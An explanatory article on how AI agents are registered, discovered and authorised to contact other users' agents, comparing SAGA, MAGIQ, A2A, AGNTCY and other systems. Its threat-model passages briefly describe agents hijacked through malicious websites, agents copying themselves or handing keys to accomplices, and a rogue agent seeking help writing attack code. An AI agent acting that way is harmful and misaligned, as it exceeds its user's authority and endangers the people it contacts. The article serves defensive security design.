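# Authorising AI agents to act for a user: discovery, contact policies and the limits of delegated authorisation

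## What does it mean to authorise an agent to contact others for a user?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that plans and carries out tasks for a person, using tools such as a calendar or an email account. Many everyday tasks involve other people, some of whom now run their own agents. Authorising an agent to contact others means deciding which other agents it may contact and whose permission it needs. The subject borrows from the older fields of access control, which computer scientists have studied since the days of shared mainframes, and cryptography, which lets one program verify another's claims.

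Suppose Alice wants to meet Bob. Her calendar agent contacts Bob's calendar agent, the two agree on a time, and Alice's agent emails a confirmation to both people. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a system of the same name, which governs contact between agents through a central registry. The agent that asks for contact, here Alice's, is the initiating agent, and Bob's is the receiving agent.

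The opening message reaches Bob's agent as a stranger's request for information about where Bob will be. Before answering, Bob's agent has to establish which agent sent the message, who owns that agent, and whether both owners allow the contact. Bob has to consent because the calendar is his. Alice's consent also matters because her agent may have misread its task or been hijacked by an attacker, and it could then approach people she never meant to involve. SAGA checks only Bob's consent, since its rules govern incoming contact. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system, designed by a team that includes two of the SAGA researchers, that requires both users' rules to permit the contact.

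### Where the demand came from

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user. Third parties could demand the identifier before dealing with an agent where private data or money was at stake. Shavit and colleagues wanted to allow anonymity elsewhere, because a universal scheme could become a means of surveillance. The identifiers were meant to deter misuse, since scammers who expect to be traced may not send an agent out at all. The group left open how to verify the identifiers, and asked whether society could adapt the certificate authorities that vouch for websites.

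SAGA appeared sixteen months later and shifted the emphasis from tracing an agent after it does harm to refusing it contact beforehand. Syros and colleagues also built and measured their system, whereas most earlier proposals for agent identity and delegation had not been implemented. In MAGIQ, which followed in May 2026, Avizheh and colleagues kept the central registry but found SAGA's rules too narrow and its cryptography vulnerable to future quantum computers. They also objected that SAGA included proofs about the secrecy and authenticity of messages but did not formally define what it means to enforce a user's policy.

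Official standards work has started with agents inside a single enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project on such agents for NIST, the US standards agency. The project's first effort leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and to Bob, Alice's agent is one of these. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes SI, for "super intelligence", where it used to write AI), has a summary of public comments, and NIST is still inviting more. For now, only research systems offer a worked-out answer to the Alice and Bob problem.

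### Identity, authentication, authorisation and delegation

In SAGA, an agent's name joins the user's email address to a label for the agent, as in alice@company.com:calendar_agent, so it identifies both the owner and the program. Anyone can type that name into a message, so authentication is needed to check that the sender is the agent it claims to be. Authorisation is the separate decision about what that agent may do.

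In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a "principal" access to information. A principal is the entity that receives permissions and is therefore accountable for their use. *AI Identity* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents and argues that widely used login and permission standards rest on assumptions about human users that don't hold for autonomous agents.

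Authentication and permission can each succeed without the other. Bob's agent may be certain that it is dealing with Alice's agent and still have good reason to turn it away, because Bob has fallen out with Alice or because her agent has sent him forty requests that day. Avizheh and colleagues similarly argue that verifiable identity is insufficient for agents that may go rogue, and that the identity must be cryptographically tied to a user, who needs policies that restrain the agent's behaviour. Permission can also be granted without establishing identity. Many online services accept an API key, a fixed string that a program presents to gain access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that such a key opens the service to any person or program that obtains it.

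Delegation means giving an agent part of a user's authority, under stated limits. NIST describes a common pattern in which users instead give the agent their own password. The agent then impersonates the user, so the service can't distinguish the agent from the user, and nobody can later work out which of them caused any damage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a credential that names both the user and the agent. Extensions to OAuth, the web's main standard for letting one application act in another, already support this.

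Alice can delegate only authority that she has. She can let her agent read her calendar and send email from her account, but she cannot grant it access to Bob's agent. The meeting therefore requires permission from both Alice and Bob, whereas in the familiar case of an app accessing a user's own account, only that user has to give permission. A scheme can handle Alice's delegation flawlessly without giving Bob any basis for deciding whether to answer.

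### Permission to make contact and permission for a request

Bob may be willing to let Alice's agent contact his own but object to what it then asks for. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) observes that SAGA separates permission to establish contact from authorisation of the requests that follow. The Provider, the service that keeps the registry of users and agents, decides whether to permit contact. It checks Bob's contact policy, his rules about which agents may reach his agent and how many times, before it releases the details that Alice's agent needs. Bob's agent authorises the requests. It issues an access token, a credential with an expiry time and a request limit, and checks the token on every message that arrives.

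That second check establishes only that the token belongs to Alice's agent, has not expired and has requests left on it. Syros and colleagues describe the token as scoped to a task, but its fields hold a random number, two timestamps, a request limit and a cryptographic key, with no description of the task. "Is Bob free on Tuesday?" and "list all of Bob's appointments this month" would therefore both pass. Bob's agent cannot use the token to decide whether it should answer the second.

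Zhou and Zhang state the general rule that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily allowed to send it to anyone. They use "permission" for the right to perform one specific operation, "grant" for giving an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under conditions, and "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. Bob's contact policy lets Alice's agent make contact, but it is not a permission, grant or approval covering the contents of his calendar.

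### The parties and the trust placed in them

In security writing, a party is "trusted" if the system's guarantees fail when that party misbehaves. A good design therefore has few trusted parties.

Both systems have four kinds of party. Users own agents, give them tasks and write their contact policies. Agents do the contacting, and both systems allow for agents that misbehave. SAGA's threat model includes agents that attackers have registered and honest agents that attackers have taken over, perhaps through a malicious website. It also includes agents that copy themselves or pass their keys to an accomplice. MAGIQ's attacker can coordinate all the agents it has corrupted and also controls the network between them.

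Both designs treat the Provider, the intermediary, as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol, applies the contact policies correctly and keeps its registry safe, but may study the data it handles. The Provider cannot read the conversation between Alice's and Bob's agents, which runs directly between them, but it learns that Alice's agent asked to reach Bob's, and when. Avizheh and colleagues say that they try to minimise what the Provider can infer but do not analyse the leak. Both designs depend heavily on the Provider being honest, since one that ignored Bob's policy could give his agent's details to anyone.

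The fourth party is the certificate authority, an outside organisation that vouches for who owns which cryptographic key. MAGIQ explicitly assumes that this authority identifies parties correctly and can tell humans from bots. SAGA assigns the check that a user is human to an external identity service. Without this check, agents could open user accounts and register further agents with no person answerable for any of them.

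SAGA and MAGIQ make different assumptions about users. SAGA assumes that attackers can open their own accounts but cannot steal another user's. MAGIQ lists users as trusted without qualification. This is hard to reconcile with one of its motivating cases, in which a malicious user's agent asks an innocent agent to help write attack code and the aim is to trace the request back to the malicious user.

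### The cryptographic tools

Most of the technology for authorising agents relies on key pairs. Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it makes public.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains, but only the private key can produce it. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a signature provides evidence of who sent the message and that nobody has altered it, and the signer cannot credibly deny having signed (non-repudiation). A signature does not hide the message. In SAGA, Alice signs her agent's name, network address and public keys, which ties the agent to her.

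Anyone checking Alice's signature must know which public key is hers. A certificate provides this information: it contains a name, a public key and the certificate authority's signature over both. In SAGA's notation, a certificate from issuer X for content m is the pair ⟨m, Sign_X(m)⟩.

TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts a connection, detects tampering, and lets the two ends authenticate each other with certificates. SAGA requires both agents to authenticate this way. Avizheh and colleagues stress that TLS has limits for this purpose, because it protects data in transit whatever request the data contains and has no way to represent a task or how many messages a task should take.

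Shared-key agreement lets two parties arrive at a common secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they exchange. SAGA uses the Diffie–Hellman method, which starts from a public prime number p and a public base g. Alice picks a secret x and publishes gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. Bob picks a secret y and publishes gʸ mod p. Each then raises the other's published number to their own secret power, and both get gˣʸ mod p. For example, suppose p = 23 and g = 5, and Alice picks 4 and Bob picks 3. Alice publishes 4, because 5⁴ = 625 leaves remainder 4, and Bob publishes 10. Alice computes 10⁴ mod 23 and Bob computes 4³ mod 23, and both get 18. An eavesdropper could try every possibility with numbers this small. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer recovers the secret in a feasible time. SAGA's receiving agent encrypts the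 access token under a key the two agents derive this way.

A hash function turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The string is easy to compute, but it is infeasible to recover the input from it or to find two inputs that give the same string. SAGA's Provider stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password. MAGIQ uses hashing far more, including to count messages, because hash functions should withstand attacks by quantum computers much better than Diffie–Hellman and the signature schemes SAGA uses. Draft NIST guidance would deprecate those methods by 2030 and retire them by 2035.

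### Lists and tickets

Long before AI agents existed, operating systems developed two ways to record who could open which file. An access control list is stored with the protected object and names the principals that may use it. A capability is held by the user, and Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object named on it.

*Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of the same 1975 paper, describes the trade-off between lists and tickets. With a list, the owner can read who has access and delete a name to remove it, but the system must search the list on every access. A ticket takes a single comparison to check, but its holder can copy it and pass the copies on, and in the simplest design the owner cannot find them. In the paper's example, a user called Doe shares a file with Smith and then remembers that it contains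 confidential information. Doe's only remedy is to destroy the file, which cuts off everyone else who was using it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to what many readers had concluded from such examples. It also rejects the claim that access control lists and capabilities are formally equivalent. The 1975 paper supports the point about revocation. It describes a scheme by David Redell in which the ticket leads to an intermediate object, which the owner can destroy without affecting the file. Doe's problem arises with the simplest kind of ticket, and a designer who plans for revocation can avoid it.

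*Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* also describes a combination of the two. The system consults the list the first time a program uses an object, then gives the processor a capability that covers later uses. This makes access fast, but changing the list has no effect on capabilities already loaded. SAGA works the same way. Bob's contact policy is the list, which the Provider consults when Alice's agent asks for contact, and the access token is the capability, which Bob's agent can check without going back to the Provider. If Bob removes Alice's agent from his policy, the Provider will refuse its next request for contact, but the agent can keep using a token it already has until the token expires or reaches its request limit, unless Bob's own agent steps in. SAGA's tokens are harder to pass around than plain capabilities because each one works only for the agent whose key it contains, but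 an attacker who controls Alice's agent can copy the key along with the token.

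## How is an agent registered and found through a provider?

Before Alice's agent can ask to contact Bob's, Alice and Bob need accounts with the Provider, and their agents need entries in its registry. MAGIQ adopts this stage from SAGA with few changes, mainly to the keys and to what the Provider signs.

### Opening a user account

Alice chooses a public identifier, such as alice@company.com, and a password. In MAGIQ, her software then generates an identity key pair, which she will use to sign statements about her agents, and a second pair, which secures her TLS connection to the Provider. In SAGA, she has only a signing pair. The certificate authority issues certificates that tie Alice's public keys to her identifier. She also gets the Provider's public keys and certificates from the authority, so she can check that she has reached the real Provider before sending her password.

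Alice sends the Provider her identifier, her password and the certificate for her signing key. The Provider asks an external identity service to confirm who she is. The suggested standard in both designs is OpenID Connect, which lets one website rely on a login at another, as when a shop lets customers sign in with a Google account. If the check succeeds and the identifier has no account yet, the Provider stores the certificate and a hash of the password. In their slides for the NDSS 2026 conference, Syros and colleagues say this procedure is meant to make users traceable within the system and to let the Provider link later agents to their owners.

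The user's part of signing up for MAGIQ took about 36 seconds in its designers' tests, compared with about 2 milliseconds for SAGA, because MAGIQ's quantum-resistant signature scheme has to compute a large tree of keys in advance. Registering an agent takes about as long. These delays occur only once for each account and each agent.

### Registering an agent

Alice now registers her calendar agent. She picks a label for it, which completes its identifier (aid), alice@company.com:calendar_agent. She also gives the agent's endpoint, where other agents can connect to it. The endpoint consists of a device name, an IP address and a port (the number that directs a connection to one program on the device).

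Alice's software generates two key pairs for the agent. The TLS pair secures its connections, and the certificate authority certifies the public key under the agent's identifier. The agent will use the identity pair to sign the message that opens a session. Alice, rather than the authority, vouches for this second pair. Instead of an identity pair, SAGA gives each agent a long-term access control key and a batch of one-time keys, from which two agents later derive a shared secret.

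In MAGIQ, Alice signs two statements about the agent:

Sign_Alice(aid, agent's identity key)

Sign_Alice(aid, endpoint, agent's TLS key, Provider's TLS key, Provider's identity key)

She logs in with her password and submits both statements, the agent's TLS certificate and its contact policy. The agent keeps its private keys on her device. The Provider verifies the certificate and the signatures, and checks that no other agent has the same identifier or endpoint. If two agents shared an identifier, a request for it could return either one, and a rule that Bob wrote for one would admit both.

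Neither protocol has the Provider connect to the endpoint to check whether the agent is there. A user could therefore register somebody else's address, but connections to it would fail because the machine there would not have the private key that matches the agent's certificate.

Finally, the Provider stores the entry and returns a signed confirmation to Alice:

Sign_Provider(aid, TLS certificate, endpoint, agent's identity key, Alice's signature on the endpoint)

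### What each signature protects against

An agent's entry in MAGIQ rests on five signed statements.

| Statement | Signer | What it ties together |
|---|---|---|
| User certificate | Certificate authority | The user's identifier and signing key |
| Agent's TLS certificate | Certificate authority | The agent's identifier and TLS key |
| Identity-key statement | User | The agent's identifier and identity key |
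| Endpoint statement | User | The agent's identifier, endpoint and TLS key, and the Provider's keys |
| Registration confirmation | Provider | The agent's identifier, TLS certificate, endpoint and identity key, and the user's endpoint signature |

Without the user certificate, an attacker, Mallory, could generate a key pair, claim it was Bob's, and use it to sign an entry for a fake calendar agent. Every later check would succeed, because each starts from the public key presented as Bob's. Both designs therefore depend on the certificate authority to certify the right person. In SAGA's prototype, Syros and colleagues ran this authority as part of the Provider, so their tests did not involve an independent one.

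The agent's TLS certificate protects against an attacker on the network. Mallory may be able to intercept a connection meant for Bob's agent, but she cannot complete it without the private key that matches the certificate. Bob's agent also checks the credentials of any agent that contacts it. When Syros and colleagues had a hostile agent contact another without valid TLS credentials, the connection failed before the two exchanged any messages.

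The identity-key statement prevents Mallory from putting a different identity key under the name of Alice's agent. With such a key, Mallory could sign requests that Bob's agent would attribute to Alice, and Bob would blame her for the consequences. MAGIQ is meant to trace each message to an agent and then to its user, and it relies on this statement to do so.

The endpoint statement partly duplicates the TLS certificate. If Mallory changed only the address in Bob's entry, callers would reach a machine that could not complete the connection. This would block contact with Bob's agent, but to impersonate it, Mallory would also need the certificate authority to issue a certificate for the agent by mistake. Even that would not be enough, because Bob's own signature covers the TLS key.

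The endpoint statement also covers the Provider's keys, which shows where Bob registered the agent. Without the keys in the statement, someone could copy his entry into another registry, attach a looser contact policy and present the copy as genuine.

In SAGA, Alice's agent shows its registration confirmation to Bob's agent when it asks for an access token, as evidence that the Provider has registered it. Syros and colleagues tested an agent that presented another agent's confirmation as its own. The receiving agent rejected the impostor because its details did not match the ones the Provider had signed. In MAGIQ, Alice stores the confirmation for use when her agent contacts others, but the handshake printed in the paper (the exchange that opens a session) does not include it. Bob's agent instead relies on a signature that the Provider issues during discovery.

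In the printed formulas for MAGIQ and SAGA's April 2025 protocol, Alice's signatures do not cover her contact policy. She sends the policy over an encrypted connection and relies on the Provider to store it unchanged. However, the conference slides by Syros and colleagues list the policy among the things a user "specifies & signs".

The signed statements have no date. If Bob replaces his laptop, the endpoint statement he signed for the old one still passes verification, and other agents depend on the Provider to send them the new statement.

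### The discovery exchange

When Alice asks for a meeting with Bob, her agent connects to the Provider and sends its own identifier and that of Bob's agent. MAGIQ's implementation uses TLS with certificates at both ends, so the Provider can verify that the request comes from Alice's agent. Without this check, anyone could send her agent's identifier, obtain the address of Bob's agent and use up Alice's permitted contacts. Syros and colleagues specify only a standard TLS session for the same connection in SAGA.

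The Provider looks up Bob's contact policy and, in MAGIQ but not SAGA, Alice's as well. It also looks up a counter of how many contacts this pair of agents has left. If the policies allow the contact and the counter is above zero, MAGIQ's Provider sends back Bob's certificate, his agent's endpoint, TLS certificate and public keys, and the two statements that Bob signed. It adds a signature that covers both this record and the identifier and identity key of Alice's agent.

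The Provider then lowers the counter by one. If Alice's agent had ten contacts left, it now has nine, even if Bob's laptop is asleep.

Alice's agent checks the reply before it connects. It verifies Bob's certificate to get a trustworthy copy of his public key, then uses that key to verify Bob's two statements. It also verifies the Provider's signature with the Provider's public key. Alice's agent can therefore detect a forged entry for Bob's agent even if the Provider is dishonest, but it still depends on the Provider to have applied the policies correctly. It then contacts Bob's agent directly.

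SAGA's reply contains much the same record, plus a one-time key that Bob has signed for his agent. The reply has no Provider signature covering both agents together.

An outage at the Provider would stop agents from making new contacts. To guard against this, Syros and colleagues divide the registry in SAGA among groups of machines and keep several copies of each part. With 2f + 1 copies, a part survives the failure of f of them, so five copies tolerate two failures. They coordinate the copies with Raft, which tolerates machines that crash but not machines that send false data.

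### Alice has to know the name already

In this exchange, Alice's agent has to supply the exact identifier of the agent it wants. It cannot request from the Provider, for example, any plumber's agent with a free slot on Tuesday. Both teams call the exchange "discovery", but "contact resolution", the term they use in their performance measurements, is more accurate. The exchange resembles the internet's domain name system, which turns a website's name into an address, but also includes a permission check.

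In MAGIQ's formal model, the initiating agent's own program first determines from the task which agent to contact. The system then checks whether that agent is registered and whether the contact is authorised. An agent that coordinates several others also lists them first, then queries the Provider about each one.

This narrow design helps privacy because nobody can browse the registry for agents to approach. The identifiers give little protection, since anyone who knows Bob's email address can guess bob@company.com:calendar_agent, and in MAGIQ's security model the identifiers of registered agents are public knowledge. Bob is protected because the Provider does not release the endpoint and keys to agents that the policies exclude.

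The drawback is that Alice and Bob must exchange their agents' names some other way. Neither system helps Alice find a useful stranger.

### Does the permission name its holder?

In MAGIQ, Alice's agent forwards the Provider's signature to Bob's agent when it opens the session. Bob's agent does not see the exchange between Alice's agent and the Provider, so it relies on this signature as evidence that the Provider approved the contact. What Bob's agent can check therefore depends on which data the Provider signed.

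The printed text of May 2026 is inconsistent about which data the signature covers. It gives two formulas for making the signature and two for verifying it. One difference between them is whether they cover a nonce, a random number that the Provider includes so that Bob's agent can recognise a permission it has seen before.

| Formula | Nonce | Record of Bob's agent | Identifier and key of Alice's agent |
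|---|---|---|---|
| Provider signs (discovery protocol) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's agent verifies (discovery protocol) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's agent verifies (handshake) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provider signs (Appendix C) | Yes | Yes | No |

A signature verifies only against the exact data that the signer used. If a programmer implemented the discovery protocol and the handshake exactly as written, the Provider's signature would fail both agents' checks and no session could begin. The programmer has to choose one list of data for both, and leaving Alice's agent off that list would create a security hole.

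Suppose the Provider's signature covers only the nonce and the record of Bob's agent. The policies allow contact between Alice's agent and Bob's, but Bob's policy excludes Mallory's. An attacker who controls Alice's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact Bob's agent, then passes the signature to Mallory's agent. Mallory's agent contacts Bob's using its own name and valid certificates, and attaches the signature. Bob's agent finds that the signature is genuine and the nonce is new. The signature doesn't show which agent the Provider approved, so Bob's agent accepts the session, which the Provider has counted against Alice's allowance.

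The nonce lets only one agent use the permission, but it does not determine which one. If the signature also covers the identifier and key of Alice's agent, Bob's agent can compare them with those in the opening message and reject Mallory's agent. Mallory's agent could then be accepted only by posing as Alice's agent, which would require that agent's private keys.

Bob's agent has one other possible defence, which is to refuse any initiating agent for which Bob has set no message or time limits. MAGIQ lets him set these limits for particular agents, but the handshake does not specify such a refusal.

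The signature in MAGIQ was probably meant to name Alice's agent. MAGIQ describes it as covering both agents' data, and in the security proof the simulated Provider signs the initiating agent's public keys along with the receiving agent's information. The paper also has unresolved cross-references, printed as "Appendix ??", and defers parts of its proofs to a full version, so the inconsistency is most likely an editing slip. This fault in the printed specification does not show that MAGIQ's software accepts permissions from the wrong agent.

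SAGA's April 2025 protocol has a similar weakness, though its formulas are consistent with one another. Bob's signature on a one-time key covers only the key and his own agent's identifier. When an agent presents the key, Bob's agent checks that the caller is registered and that the key is valid, but leaves the contact policy to the Provider. On this description, a corrupted agent could give an unused one-time key to any other registered agent, which could exchange it for its own access token. Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks, but not the transfer of an unused one-time key. In one of the attacks they tested, an agent used a token that Bob's agent had issued to another agent, and this failed because the token contains the rightful holder's key.

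### Humans, identities and addresses

Registration links each agent to an account. Both systems rely on the external identity service to link the account to a person, and SAGA also relies on it to confirm that the user is human.

OpenID Connect shows the Provider that somebody logged in to an account elsewhere, but it does not by itself verify that a human did, because an agent with access to Alice's browser might be able to log in. The Provider therefore needs an identity service that has separately established that the account holder is human.

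The human check also takes place only once, when the user opens an account. After that, registering an agent requires the user's password and signing key, so malicious software that obtained both from Alice's laptop could register more agents in her name. Syros and colleagues count self-registration among the attacks that SAGA stops, because an agent cannot pass the human check. This reasoning holds for an agent that tries to open a new account, but the safety of an existing account depends on a separate assumption that attackers never obtain the user's credentials or secret keys. That assumption is hard to meet when the agent and the user's keys are on the same device, as they were in MAGIQ's experiments.

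Both systems also need to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many identities to get around limits that apply to each one. Neither protocol caps the number of agents per user, and although the Provider refuses a second account under the same email address, people can have several addresses. Syros and colleagues argue that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because every agent must have a unique, registered identity, and they add in their slides that linking identities to users prevents the mass creation of agents. But a uniqueness check only stops two agents from sharing a name, so one person can still register many agents under different names.

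The gap matters because the Provider counts contacts separately for each pair of agents. If Bob allows each agent from company.com to make contact 25 times, an employee who registers four agents can make contact 100 times. To prevent this, the identity service would have to admit each person only once, and the Provider would have to either limit how many agents each person registers or count contacts from all of a person's agents together.

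The slides also say that users "trust each other". This is hard to reconcile with SAGA's threat model, in which attackers register their own agents.

SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public IP address at which others can reach it directly. Syros and colleagues made this assumption to avoid dealing with network address translation, which lets a home router share one public address among several devices. But they designed SAGA for agents on personal devices, and many laptops and phones connect through such a router or a mobile network that works the same way. Their addresses also change as their owners move around. Because the user's signature covers the address, Bob would have to sign and register a new endpoint whenever he took his laptop from home to the office, unless he routed connections through a relay with a fixed address. MAGIQ's users would have the same problem, because its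 endpoint statement also covers the IP address.

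## Where do other discovery systems check permission?

In SAGA and MAGIQ, the Provider applies Bob's contact policy before it gives out his agent's address. Most other discovery systems for agents publish the address and leave the receiving agent to accept or refuse whoever contacts it. A few newer ones first check the listed agent or the organisation that runs the directory, but the agent that asks for the address still faces no check until it makes contact.

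One reason is that work on discovery mostly takes the caller's point of view. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen systems by five components: lookup, name, description, trust and interaction. Trust here mainly means whether the caller can rely on the name and description it has found. None of the five components directly covers whether Bob should let the caller reach him.

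### Agent Cards at a fixed web address

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. Whoever runs an A2A agent publishes a file called an Agent Card at a fixed path on their web domain (/.well-known/agent-card.json), so a caller that knows the domain can fetch it. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the card gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and how callers should authenticate.

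In A2A, an agent's card is normally public, but the address it points to requires authentication. Ghumare warns developers against putting both behind the same login, because a new client could then never discover the agent. Each operator therefore decides whom to admit, and checks permission when a client contacts the agent.

A2A lets operators withhold some details by having an agent serve a second, extended card only to authenticated callers. The project's 2025 guidance also suggests access control on the card itself if it contains an internal address or describes sensitive skills. A company could use this to check callers before they learn the address, much as SAGA's Provider does, but the protocol does not require it.

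Version 1.0 of A2A, which the project froze in March 2026, specifies how to sign a card. The signature protects against an attack called shadowing, in which Mallory copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that clients send their tasks to her. The operator's software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that identical cards produce identical data. It then signs that data and attaches the signature, along with a label for the key. The client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if Mallory has changed the address.

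Mallory could instead sign the whole forged card with her own key and direct the client to her own public key, and the signature would pass verification. Ghumare therefore separates the card's integrity, which the signature protects, from the signer's identity, which the client has to establish some other way. In SAGA and MAGIQ, the certificate authority establishes the signer's identity. Many A2A cards may be unsigned, since signing is optional for servers and verification is optional for clients, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents.

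Public cards also reveal more than a particular caller needs. According to *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, a card exposes all of an agent's capabilities during discovery, and showing everyone the same card makes the agent easy to track from one setting to another. The draft proposes a card that lets the agent disclose selected parts.

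### Directories that search by skill

A2A does not help Carol, who needs a piano tuner but doesn't know any tuner's web domain. She could instead search a directory that indexes agents by what they do. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes one from AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure.

Each agent has a record, and the record's hash is its identifier. To search, a client first looks up a skill to get a list of record identifiers, then looks up which registries hold those records. Many servers share these lookup tables in a distributed hash table, so no single company has to run the index.

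A query must name one skill and can add fields of work, such as healthcare, or features. The client fetches a list for each term and keeps the records that appear on all of them:

C = P_skill ∩ P_field ∩ P_feature

For example, if records 4, 7 and 9 offer appointment booking and records 7, 9 and 12 belong to music services, a search for both returns 7 and 9. If the list for a field is missing, the client ignores that condition and may return agents from other fields. The conditions help a caller narrow a search but do not work as a security barrier.

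Anyone who downloads a record can detect tampering by recomputing its hash. Signatures are optional. AGNTCY also lets publishers prove that a record's name belongs to their web domain by signing the record with a private key and hosting the matching public key on that domain.

Muscariello and colleagues leave access policies to each registry. AGNTCY (2026) describes permissions for individual operations, such as permission to read but not write, and its public testbed admits only users and organisations on an allow list. The testbed checks this list before the caller learns an agent's address. However, the directory's administrator keeps the list, and it controls access to the directory rather than to a particular agent's record, so Bob cannot use it to let Alice's agent see his record and keep Mallory's out.

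The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) works more like a web search engine. Operators publish descriptions of their agents on their own domains, and indexing services either crawl the domains or accept submissions. The receiving side checks permission when another agent contacts it. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that leads to a document containing its public keys. The caller includes its identifier and a signature in its first request. The receiving side fetches the caller's public key, verifies the signature, checks permission, and can return a token for later requests. No central authority has to vouch for either agent, but this exchange doesn't prevent a stranger from finding the receiving agent's address.

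The Agent Name Service borrows from the domain name system. Agents register names in a directory, which callers use to find them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) uses the service for discovery within a larger design. Discovery is meant to take account of what agents can do, but other components handle access control and policy enforcement. A caller can therefore look up an agent's name easily even if policy later prevents contact.

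### Checks on the listing instead of the caller

OpenAgenet uses language closer to SAGA's. In *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, Xu (2026) argues that discovery is a form of controlled exposure and needs its own authorisation. A registrar first checks that the publisher controls the agent's keys. A central service called the Root then accepts and signs the listing. Discovery nodes copy the signed listings and answer searches, but each node may list agents only in the fields it is authorised to cover. For example, a node authorised for manufacturing may not list medical agents, even if it can obtain their details.

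These rules restrict the directory's operators. They would stop an unauthorised node from advertising Bob's agent, but they don't let Bob choose which callers see the listing on an authorised node. His agent checks the caller when a request arrives. The request carries a signature that covers the caller, the intended recipient, the time, a random number and a hash of the content, so Bob's agent can reject requests that Mallory has copied, altered or redirected, but it still has to decide whether Bob wants to hear from the caller.

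Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, concentrate on proving that a listing is genuine. Suppose a company with the domain abc.com registers an agent:

1. The registry checks that the company controls abc.com, by having it add a specified entry to the domain's DNS records.
2. The registry adds its own suffix to form a new name, such as abc.com.atiagent.cn, and binds the agent's public key to it.
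3. It records the registration in a transparency log, which lets outsiders detect later changes, and publishes the agent's details.
4. Separate services called resolvers copy the details from approved registries and answer searches by name or capability.

Before it replies, a resolver removes agents whose registration has expired or been revoked, and agents from registries that have lost approval. The caller can then choose from three levels of verification. The basic level checks certificates, the next adds the transparency log, and the highest also checks signed DNS records that tie the agent's key to its domain. These checks protect the caller from fake agents, but the search procedure has no step for deciding whether the caller may learn an agent's address. Zhang and colleagues list privacy-preserving discovery as future work.

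Domain validation also suits companies better than people. If Bob's employer controls company.com, the check shows that somebody with access to the company's DNS settings approved the registration, but not that Bob did. Zhang and colleagues allow other checks for agents without a domain, including a review by an organisation or proof that the agent holds a key.

### One search for Bob's agent in two systems

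Suppose Bob is a piano tuner whose calendar agent takes bookings, and Carol has just moved to town. Carol's agent searches a directory like AGNTCY's, with registries that anyone can read, for music services that offer appointment booking. It finds the record for Bob's agent, downloads it and verifies the hash. The record lists the agent's skills, author and endpoint. Bob's agent can't refuse Carol's agent until it connects to that endpoint.

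Mallory can run the same search and collect the endpoint of every piano tuner in the directory without contacting any of them, so Bob may never find out that she looked. She can later flood the endpoints with requests or probe them for weaknesses.

With SAGA or MAGIQ, Carol's agent needs the identifier of Bob's agent before it can query the Provider. If Carol finds the identifier on a leaflet, her agent can do so, and the Provider either refuses the request or returns the endpoint and keys.

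| What Carol's agent learns | Open directory | Provider, policy refuses | Provider, policy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents with the same skill | Yes | No | No |
| The skills of Bob's agent | Yes | No | No |
| Its endpoint | Yes | No | Yes |
| That it exists | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

The last row depends on how the Provider words a refusal. If it gives different answers for an agent that does not exist and an agent that Carol may not contact, she can guess identifiers and learn which ones exist. A2A has a rule against the same leak for tasks. Ghumare explains that an agent should not let callers distinguish a task that does not exist from one they may not see.

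Bob gains less from the Provider if he wants new customers. His rule would have to admit people he has never met, so it would also admit Mallory, though only as often as the rule allowed.

### What each approach gives up

Open discovery's main advantage is that it lets strangers meet, which clearly benefits Carol and Bob. Chang and colleagues predict that free connection between agents would also give the agents access to information now locked inside separate platforms and make people less dependent on those platforms.

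Open systems also make it hard for one company to shut Bob out. Muscariello and colleagues designed AGNTCY's directory to work without a single root of trust, and anyone with a web domain can publish an A2A card. Some gatekeepers still exist. Each ANP indexing service chooses which domains to crawl, and an organisation joining AGNTCY's public network has to set up cryptographic trust between its servers and the network's (AGNTCY, 2026). It requests this by submitting its details through the project's code repository. But if one index leaves Bob out, callers may still find him through another or through his own website.

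A Provider, by contrast, can shut Bob out of the whole system. But it also hides his agent's endpoint, which makes the agent harder to flood or attack. This protection weakens as the Provider gives out the endpoint, because Alice's agent can remember it or pass it on, and removing Alice from the policy does not make it secret again. Bob's agent therefore has to check credentials at contact in either kind of system.

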